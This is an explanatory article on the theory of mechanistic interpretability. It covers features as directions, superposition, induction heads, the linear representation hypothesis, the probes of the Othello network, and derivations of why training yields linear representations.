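# The theory of mechanistic interpretability: why networks represent features as directions, which circuits form, and what counts as an interpretation

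## What would a theory of mechanistic interpretability have to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a network as it runs, change some of them, and try to reconstruct the algorithm that turns a photograph into a label or a sentence into a guess at the next word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The comparison is good, except that nobody wrote source code for the network. Engineers choose its layout and training procedure, and training sets its weights.

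Since about 2020, this work has revealed regularities across networks of different sizes, trained for different tasks. The theory of mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain them and to establish what would make an account of a network's internal workings correct. It requires some concepts from machine learning and a few terms of its own.

### Networks and training

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias, $b$), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In much theoretical work that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron's output, its activation, is then

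$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w \cdot x$ is a dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. If the total is positive the neuron is on. Otherwise it is off and contributes nothing further along.

Neurons come in layers, and the activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector. For a layer of 500 neurons, each possible vector is a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Much of the theory is about geometry in this space.

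Most current research concerns transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is the token's residual stream, and after $\ell$ layers it equals

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

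with $h_0$ the starting vector. The MLP terms (for "multi-layer perceptron") come from blocks of ordinary neurons that work on each token separately. The attention terms come from attention heads, which move information between tokens: for each token, a head computes how much to draw on each token up to that point, and adds a linearly transformed mixture of their streams. Which tokens a head draws on and what it carries over from them are separate matters, governed by separate weight matrices, and this makes heads easier to take apart than they look.

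The residual stream does no processing. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that you could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. The stream's coordinate axes are therefore not special. The axes of an MLP's hidden layer do matter, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that really came next. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights and biases $\theta$ at once, over and over, by the rule

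$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

Here $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss $\mathcal{L}$ rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step downhill. No concepts or algorithms appear in the rule, but it is completely explicit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone can write down a network's equations of motion and record every weight at every step, which is far more than most sciences of complex systems can hope for. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory.

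### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations, such as a picture containing a curve at a certain angle or a sentence being in French. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. A network represents a feature as a direction if the feature's strength is how far the activation extends along that vector, so a dot product with the vector is enough to read the feature.

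Suppose a layer has three coordinates and the direction for "French" is $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. A French sentence produces the activation $(2, 1, 4)$, so the reading along $d$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 4 = 2.0$. An English sentence produces $(-1, 0.5, 4)$, which gives a reading of $-0.2$. The third coordinate doesn't affect either reading because $d$ is 0 there, so it can represent something else.

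In practice, the researcher has to find $d$. One way is to fit a linear probe, a simple classifier, to activations from sentences with known labels. The researcher can then steer the network by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the network runs, and observe the output. Adding $3d$ to the English sentence's activation gives $(0.8, 2.9, 4)$ and raises the reading from $-0.2$ to $2.8$. If the network relies on this direction, it should now treat the sentence as French. Otherwise, the probe has found information that the network holds but doesn't use.

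When researchers have no labels, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then inspect the dictionary's entries to find out what they stand for. A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting curves by combining detectors for lines and simpler curves.

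The definitions of these words are less settled than a glossary suggests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a feature: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second, properties that humans understand, is too narrow because a network might detect a regularity in chemistry that no chemist has noticed. The paper uses the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but acknowledges that it is slightly circular.

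### From one vision model to a list of puzzles

Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks long before the field had its name. Work on concepts spread over many units goes back to the 1980s, and probes for grammatical structure were popular in the second half of the 2010s. The present programme dates from March 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The paper made three deliberately speculative claims: features are the fundamental units of networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. It modelled these on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which (that cells form much as crystals do) was badly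 wrong.

The evidence for particular cases was nonetheless detailed. For a family of curve-detecting neurons, the team used their understanding of the circuit to set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons quickly make a circuit hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 connections at once.

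Over the next two years, much of the research moved to language models, and by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of weights. Five findings from this period make up most of what a theory has to explain.

- Properties as different as the gender of a word and a chatbot's tendency to refuse a request behave like directions, in that researchers can find a vector for the property and use it to shift the output.
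- Networks can hold more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap; this is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues produced in small artificial networks and which remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, are careful to say.
- ReLU neurons, each on or off, cut activation space into regions, or polytopes, and the network applies a different affine map (a linear map plus a constant) in each, so that Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, doubted that directions could be the basic unit at all.
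- Some internal structures appear abruptly although training proceeds by small steps, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found one such change early in the training of every language model they studied with more than one layer, visible as a bump in the loss.
- During that bump the models form induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

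The first and third findings are in tension. If the network is a different linear map in every region, it is surprising that some fixed directions seem to mean almost the same thing nearly everywhere.

### Three things that go by the name of theory

When researchers ask for a theory of all this, they may be asking for any of three things.

A theory would have to explain, among other things, why networks represent features as directions when they could in principle store a property in some curved or scrambled way. One possible answer is that each layer begins with a linear map, so a later neuron can pick up a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, and would need several steps otherwise. This argument is based on what is convenient for a network with a certain architecture and leaves out the training process.

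A theory would also have to explain which circuits training builds. Given the data, the architecture and the update rule, it would predict which mechanisms form, when they form, and in preference to which alternatives. Simon and colleagues call the field that aims to do this learning mechanics, and they hope it will be to interpretability roughly what physics is to biology. They separate the task of making interpretability's working assumptions precise, including the assumption that features are directions, from the task of explaining how mechanisms develop. The two tasks may well share their mathematics, since a complete account of training would presumably also predict the shape of the representations. But no such account exists, and researchers currently use different tools for each task.

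Finally, a theory needs a standard of correctness for deciding when a claim about a network is true and what evidence would show it. This is needed because plausible interpretations are easy to produce. The announcement of *Foundations of Interpretability*, a workshop at the mathematics institute IPAM in Los Angeles, noted that even an untrained model can yield explanations that look compelling but are uninformative. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps at which inference tends to go wrong. The first is concluding that a network uses information because the information is present. A probe may read a property from a layer although nothing downstream depends on it. Similarly, scientists can decode the category of a seen object from many visual areas of the human brain, but only some of those areas predict how the person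 will categorise it. The second is concluding what a part does from the fact that it matters. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The silencing upsets other circuits downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. Language models pose a similar difficulty, since later components can partly compensate for an attention head that a researcher has knocked out.

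Induction heads show that answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. For an induction head to copy correctly, each token's residual stream has to record which token came just before it. A theory of representations can explain why this record would be linear, because the induction head can then read it with a single matrix multiplication. But the explanation would apply equally well to a model that never formed induction heads, such as one with a single attention layer. It therefore can't be used to predict when the heads will appear or to explain why they appear so suddenly.

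A theory of training that could predict the exact step at which induction heads form would still leave open what they contribute to the finished model. Olsson and colleagues defined these heads narrowly, by how they behave on repeated sequences of random tokens, then made the much broader claim that they are responsible for most of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. In small attention-only models the evidence is causal, because removing the heads sharply reduces in-context learning. In large models it is mainly correlational. Predicting more exactly when the heads form would not show that they cause in-context learning, since two abilities can arrive together without one producing the other. And a researcher who had established by careful intervention exactly what every induction head in a finished model does would still be unable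 to explain why gradient descent produced them.

### The theoretical programmes

Calls for a theory began soon after the first findings. By early 2023, *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, an essay from the AI safety community, had argued that methods that work on small models would probably not become reliable on large ones without a much more general mathematics. The essay acknowledged that rigorous work is slow, that engineering practice changes quickly, and that a trained network might lack whatever property of nature lets physics describe it so well with equations. Its main analogy was algebraic topology, where mathematicians spent years on unglamorous definitions about the boundaries of triangles before they had a powerful way to think about high-dimensional shapes. One commenter replied that there were already many theories of deep learning, but the connections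 between them were missing.

More organised efforts followed in 2025 and 2026. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that some of the field's problems come from its concepts and styles of explanation, and that philosophers should be ongoing partners in solving them. The learning-mechanics programme, published in April 2026, listed ten open problems, including how to define "feature" formally. It also stated that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. The IPAM workshop, whose organisers include the mathematician Terence Tao, was scheduled for late August and early September. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, is due to hold a workshop called *Interpretability as a Science* on 11 December 2026.

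Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory science, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions that work in particular cases. The pragmatists can do without a theory of why features are directions, and perhaps without one of how circuits form, but they will find it harder to avoid the question of what makes an interpretation correct. For example, an engineer might find a vector that makes a model refuse fewer requests and report having found how the model represents refusal. The experiment doesn't show this, because, as Barez and colleagues observe about this case, the direction may be only one of several structures that produce refusals.

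## What does it mean for a feature to be a direction?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Its most famous evidence came in 2013, before the transformer, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vectors learned by a language model allowed a kind of arithmetic. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". If the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", it is natural to call that vector the gender direction.

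How well this works depends heavily on which words you try. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies but under 30% on BATS, a larger one (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its current form in their 2022 paper on superposition. They call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $W_i$ and the activation is the sum

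$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots,$$

where $x_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. The features themselves can be very non-linear functions of the input, and a network may need many layers to work out that a sentence is sarcastic. Only the step from the strengths $x_i$ to the activation has to be linear.

Two years later Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition had conflated the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah cares much more about the second claim, because a feature that occupies a plane, as the days of the week seem to, can still add and scale. If features did neither, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret weights.

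The 2022 statement is also unclear about how many features it covers. Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with separating a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. A single good counterexample would refute the strong form, and there are already several candidates, including the days of the week. The weak form needs only one clear example, so researchers can't use it to predict whether the next feature they look for will be a direction.

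### Reading, steering and the choice of an inner product

Victor Veitch recalled in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that he soon stopped trying to decide whether the linear representation hypothesis was true and tried to work out what it meant instead. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three notions in use. The subspace notion is that the differences between matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" all lie along one line. The measurement notion is that a linear probe can read the concept. The intervention notion is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

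It isn't obvious that a vector which satisfies one of these notions will satisfy the others. Park and colleagues connected them at the last layer of a language model, where the computation is simple. The model has a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word, and the probability of a word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$. Dividing the probabilities of two words and taking the logarithm gives

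$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

Suppose every male–female pair of words differs along one direction, $\bar\gamma$. Then the right-hand side is a positive multiple of $\lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma$ for every pair. This links the subspace notion to measurement, because the direction the pairs share also works as a probe for whether the next word will be the female one.

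Steering a feature generally needs a different vector from reading it. In a two-dimensional model, suppose the gender direction among the word vectors is $(1, 0)$ and the English-to-French direction is $(1, 1)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the text's vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king", but also of "roi" over "king", because $(1,0) \cdot (1,1) = 1$. You would read gender along $(1, 0)$ but steer it along $(1, -1)$, which changes gender alone because its dot product is 1 with the gender direction and 0 with the French one.

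The mismatch comes from using the ordinary dot product to compare directions, and nothing in training favours that choice. If you multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every text vector by the inverse transpose of $A$, the model's predictions stay exactly the same while the angles between concepts change. Park and colleagues therefore looked for a better inner product (a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, which defines lengths and angles). They required it to be zero for any two concepts that can vary independently, as gender and language can, and called it a causal inner product. It has the form $u^\top M v$ for some matrix $M$. In the example,

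$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

makes gender and French orthogonal, and multiplying the reading direction $(1, 0)$ by $M$ gives $(1, -1)$, the steering vector. Their theorem is that this holds in general, provided there are enough independent concepts to span the space.

To estimate $M$ for a real model, they assumed that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly chosen word is French doesn't help you much to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. More than one $M$ fits this assumption, and they used the simplest, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

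They tested the theory on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between matched words lined up with the concept's direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. When they steered the model on "Long live the", its top prediction changed from "king" to "queen", and at the highest steering strength "king" fell out of the top five.

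These results are good, but they cover a narrow class of features. The method needs pairs of single words that differ in one respect, so there is no obvious way to apply it to sycophancy. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended it to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them. But the theory still covers only the last layer. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, as Lee and colleagues point out, and there is no settled explanation for this.

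Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. When the coordinates change by a matrix $A$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top} w$. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to use one in place of the other, but doing so assumes an inner product. They find a related error in work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who added a vector to activations, which depends on the vector's length, and also removed each activation's component along that vector, which depends only on the line it spans. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions worked and object only to treating the two results as evidence about a single object.

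### Nearly everything is nearly orthogonal

Park and colleagues also reported that most pairs among their 27 concepts were close to orthogonal under the estimated inner product, and took this as a sign that the inner product reflected meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and its follow-up, argues that near-orthogonality should be expected anyway. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2. The inverse covariance matrix also pushes word vectors apart. In a model with at least as many dimensions as words, it could make them all exactly orthogonal, and then any taxonomy would pass the test, whether or not it made sense.

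Real models have far more words than dimensions, so the critics checked what happens in practice. They invented categories of unrelated words (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and got plots much like those for animals and mammals. Word vectors from an untrained model gave similar plots. Words for joy were roughly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. One reader replied that the axes of these plots are computed from the same words the plots display, so the plots would look alike whatever the categories were. If so, they are weak evidence for either side.

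The objection removes most of the support that orthogonality gave to the causal inner product. It weakens the other experiments much less, because Park and colleagues compared their matched pairs with 100,000 random ones, and a random vector would not reliably turn "king" into "queen". Even in the orthogonality data, the departures from zero may be meaningful, since verb concepts overlapped with each other, as did the language pairs, and chance alone would not group them by meaning.

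### The board inside the Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns to place black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to continue lists of legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then used probes to try to read the state of each square from the transformer's activations. Linear probes did badly, but non-linear probes, which are small networks, did very well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives the error of the non-linear probes as 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on an untrained one, so the probes were not simply computing the board state from scratch. The board state looked like a feature that the network used but did not represent linearly.

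In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead asked whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

| Probe | Lowest accuracy across layers | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |
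| Linear, on an untrained network | 33.9% | 37.0% |

Always guessing the most likely colour for a square at that point in the game scores 61.8%, so at its worst the linear probe for colour had learned almost nothing.

Algebra explains the gap between the linear and non-linear probes. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ on Black's turns and $-1$ on White's. The disc is black exactly when $m \times t = 1$. A linear probe can take a weighted sum of $m$ and $t$, but no weighted sum gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is presumably why the non-linear probes succeeded.

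Other evidence suggests that the success of "mine" and "yours" reflects the network's workings and not just the researchers' ingenuity. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the push to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 achieved with the earlier, more complicated method. They also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, as one would expect if the network tracks the board in these terms.

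Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on which feature you ask about, as Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. You could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Since Newton's law uses the square, that may be the only form the network uses.

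### Readable, used and complete

One Othello network contains information about the board that it doesn't seem to use to choose its moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared networks of different depths. Linear probes on the first layer did about equally well whether the network had one layer, four or eight. But shifting activations along the board directions failed to control the moves of the one-layer network, which still played legally about 95% of the time. The four-layer network responded to these shifts much as the eight-layer one did.

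A network can also use a feature without relying on it completely. Towards the end of a game, the eight-layer network often computes the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. Changing its representation of the board still changes its moves late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has several circuits for the same job.

Both of these are claims about one feature at a time. A much bigger claim is that such features account for the whole activation. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state the hypothesis this way, with a layer's information as a weighted sum of feature vectors. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes it exact: there is one fixed matrix $A$, whose columns are the feature directions, such that for every input $x$

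$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation and $z(x)$ lists the strengths of the features, at most $K$ of which are above zero. The limit $K$ is essential. Without it the claim would be trivial, since any activation is a sum of vectors along the coordinate axes. With it, and if the features occur in a rich enough range of combinations, the paper proves a kind of uniqueness: a rival dictionary that is also efficient must be the same one, or else use at least twice as many features on some input.

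No one has shown that a large model's activations have this form. When Anthropic extracted 13 million features from one of its Claude models, some were for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the model also had information about individual coffee shops there. Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many features were still missing, and that the rarest might be impossible to extract. This inference assumes that the model stores everything it has learned as features.

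Even if an activation were entirely a sum of feature directions, later layers might not be able to read each term with a dot product, because overlapping directions interfere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats linear representation and linear access as separate assumptions, and proves a gap between what linear and non-linear decoders can recover.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

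Lee and colleagues counted five papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025. Many of the later ones cite it to justify a method, such as a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. Lee and colleagues object that most of them rely on the weak form, which says only that some features are directions. No result can refute this, because a feature that turns out not to be a direction can be left out of the "some". The Othello example suggests that the hypothesis can also be defended by redefining a feature until a linear probe works.

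Their remedy is to make every claim specific to a model, a location inside it, a feature and a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$. The feature is then linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at that location, $y(x)$ is the true value of the feature, $\ell$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error allowed. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim. By this standard the two Othello results don't conflict. With a tolerance of 5%, "black" fails at every layer and "mine" passes at most of them.

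This is a clear improvement, and it would stop people from citing a result about gender in the last layer of LLaMA-2 to justify a probe for honesty in the middle of another model. But the definition is too easy to satisfy for rare features. If a feature is absent from 99% of inputs, a probe with $W = 0$ that always predicts "absent" is wrong only 1% of the time, so it passes any tolerance of 1% or more without using the activation. Researchers would need to set $\varepsilon$ well below the error of the best constant guess, or use a loss that penalises missed cases more heavily.

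The remedy also has a drawback, because it replaces one hypothesis about neural networks with endlessly many small ones, and testing them one by one would never show why so many are true. A general claim could still be testable if it predicted which features will be linear. Lee and colleagues describe one candidate. Merullo and colleagues found that a relation such as the one between countries and their capitals tends to be linear when the paired words often occur together in the training data, while rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, tend not to be.

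## Why would training produce directions?

To predict which features a network will represent as directions, we need to know why it represents any feature that way. The proposed causes are the architecture, the statistics of text, the training objective together with the optimiser, and the order in which a network learns things. More than one could contribute.

### Cheap to read

The architectural argument is that a later neuron can read a feature in one step if a dot product can pick it out. Elhage and colleagues call such features linearly accessible. A feature encoded nonlinearly would require extra neurons, and perhaps an extra layer, wherever a later computation depended on it.

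The way neurons write to the residual stream also favours directions. A neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector of output weights, scaled by its activation, to the stream. If one neuron detects French, the stream represents "French" as a direction, with no further learning needed. Elhage and colleagues also mention statistical efficiency. A neuron that has learned to use a direction on some inputs will respond to it in the same way on unfamiliar ones, whereas a more flexible way of reading activations might require learning a separate rule for each region of activation space.

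A commenter on the essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* suggested that linear codes may also handle interference between features better. If two features have strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1, reading along the first direction gives $x_1 + 0.1x_2$. The error is $0.1x_2$, however strong the first feature is. If the network relied on the square of that reading, the error would be $0.2x_1x_2 + 0.01x_2^2$, which grows with $x_1$. With many overlapping features, a code whose errors add up seems safer. The commenter suspected that linear codes are provably the most robust in this situation, but had no proof.

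All of this shows that directions would be convenient, but not that gradient descent finds them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a network with several layers can store and retrieve features non-linearly. They think this is usually inefficient, but offer that view as an intuition. Lee and colleagues consider it largely speculative that networks prefer retrieval that takes little computation.

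An activation also doesn't have to be a sum of feature directions for its features to be easy to read. A layer with two neurons might encode a quantity $x$ as $(x, x^2)$. A dot product with $(1, 0)$ recovers $x$ exactly, but the activation moves along a parabola as $x$ grows. In the terms of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, $x$ is linearly accessible because a linear probe can recover it, but it isn't linearly represented because the encoding isn't linear. The argument from easy reading also applies equally to every feature, so it can't explain why some are linear and others aren't.

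### Words that keep the same company

A different kind of explanation puts the cause in the text. It began with word vectors, which are simpler than transformers because each word has one vector regardless of context. Methods for making them rely on how often words appear near each other, usually measured by pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w, w') = \log \frac{p(w, w')}{p(w)\,p(w')}.$$

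This is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would produce.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, modelled a text as generated by a slowly drifting topic. The topic is a vector $c$ of length 1, and the probability of a word $w$ at any moment is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$, where $v_w$ is the word's vector. They also assumed isotropy, that is, that the word vectors are spread roughly evenly in all directions. The normalising sum $\sum_w \exp(c \cdot v_w)$ is then almost the same for every topic, so they could treat it as a constant $Z$.

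Neighbouring words share nearly the same topic. The probability of seeing $w$ and $w'$ together is therefore about the average of $\exp(c \cdot (v_w + v_{w'}))/Z^2$ over all topics. In $d$ dimensions the exponent behaves like a Gaussian variable with variance $\|v_w + v_{w'}\|^2/d$, and the average of $e^X$ for such a variable is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. This gives

$$\log p(w, w') \approx \frac{\|v_w + v_{w'}\|^2}{2d} - 2\log Z, \qquad \log p(w) \approx \frac{\|v_w\|^2}{2d} - \log Z,$$

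and subtracting the second expression for each word from the first leaves

$$\text{PMI}(w, w') \approx \frac{v_w \cdot v_{w'}}{d}.$$

Analogies follow from one more assumption, which earlier researchers had already proposed. The word "he" appears near "king" more often than near "queen", and the factor is about the same as for "man" and "woman". For "food" both factors are close to 1. If the factors match for every word $\chi$ in the vocabulary, taking logarithms gives

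$$v_\chi \cdot (v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}}) \approx v_\chi \cdot (v_{\text{man}} - v_{\text{woman}}) \quad \text{for all } \chi.$$

There are far more words than dimensions and their vectors point every way, so the two differences must be nearly the same vector.

Each of these equations is noisy. When Arora and colleagues fitted vectors to the PMI of words in Wikipedia, the average error per term was 17%, enough in principle to obscure the difference between the right answer to an analogy and the runner-up. They proved that using so many equations averages out the noise, shrinking the relative error by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ words and $d$ dimensions. With 300 dimensions and their vocabulary of 68,430 words, the error shrinks to about a fifteenth of its original size.

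Isotropy is the weak point. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, point out that it would give the table of PMI values $d$ identical eigenvalues, whereas the real eigenvalues vary widely and the leading eigenvectors carry meaning. Their own model describes each word by a list of attributes with values $+1$ or $-1$, such as female or male and royal or not, each of which affects the word's company independently of the others. Independent effects multiply, so their logarithms add. With two attributes $a_1$ and $a_2$, and leaving out a constant,

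$$\text{PMI}(i, j) = \gamma_1\, a_1(i)\,a_1(j) + \gamma_2\, a_2(i)\,a_2(j),$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how strongly each attribute matters. The word vectors $(\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,a_1, \sqrt{\gamma_2}\,a_2)$ reproduce this table exactly. "King" is then $(-\sqrt{\gamma_1}, \sqrt{\gamma_2})$, and king minus man plus woman is exactly queen.

The model also explains why analogies survive when researchers delete from the corpus the word pairs that make them up. Each attribute shapes the whole table, so the rest of the vocabulary is enough to recover its direction. In simulations by Korchinski and colleagues, the analogies survived added noise and the removal of 85% of the words. On Wikipedia, vectors built from the logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios, as the model predicts.

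But both derivations assume much of what needs explaining. They require that changing a word's gender multiplies the frequency of its neighbours by factors that don't depend on the rest of its meaning, and that assumption makes directions hard to avoid. Other regularities produce other shapes. For example, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives a circle of months from how months co-occur. A transformer is also very different from a table of word counts, because its activations depend on the whole text so far. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) moves closer to transformers with an analysis in which concepts emerge as the principal components of the training data's statistics.

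### What softmax and gradient descent add

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from next-token prediction. In its model, every possible next word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of them. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, and the next word, "king" or "queen", settles both. As in the last-layer analysis by Park and colleagues, the model uses softmax, so the probability of a word is proportional to $\exp(f \cdot g)$, where $f$ is the context's vector and $g$ is the word's.

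Their first theorem resembles the argument from word counts, with contexts in place of neighbouring words. Suppose the model gives the same odds of female against male in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. Then for each such $f$,

$$f \cdot \big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big) = f \cdot \big(g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man})\big),$$

so the two differences agree, at least within the space that these contexts span. The condition holds if the concepts are independent. In real language it often fails, since a sentence about a nurse and a sentence about a bishop can both leave gender open and still suggest very different odds.

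In simulations, however, directions appeared even when Jiang and colleagues chose the dependencies between concepts at random. They traced this to the contexts that do determine gender. After a female context, "king" should have probability zero, but softmax can only approach zero as $f \cdot v$ grows, where $v = g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$. After a male context, $f \cdot v$ has to become ever more negative. Many directions for $v$ can do both, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one $v$ takes.

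With the context vectors held fixed, gradient descent drives $v$ towards the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. Suppose the female context is $(2, 1)$ and the male one is $(-2, 1)$. Then $v = (1, 1)$ separates them, with readings of 3 and $-1$. The vector $(1, 0)$ is shorter, but it gives readings of 2 and $-2$, so its weaker reading is further from zero. Gradient descent therefore turns $v$ towards $(1, 0)$. The difference between "woman" and "man" may start out pointing elsewhere, but it is trained on the same two contexts, so it converges to the same direction.

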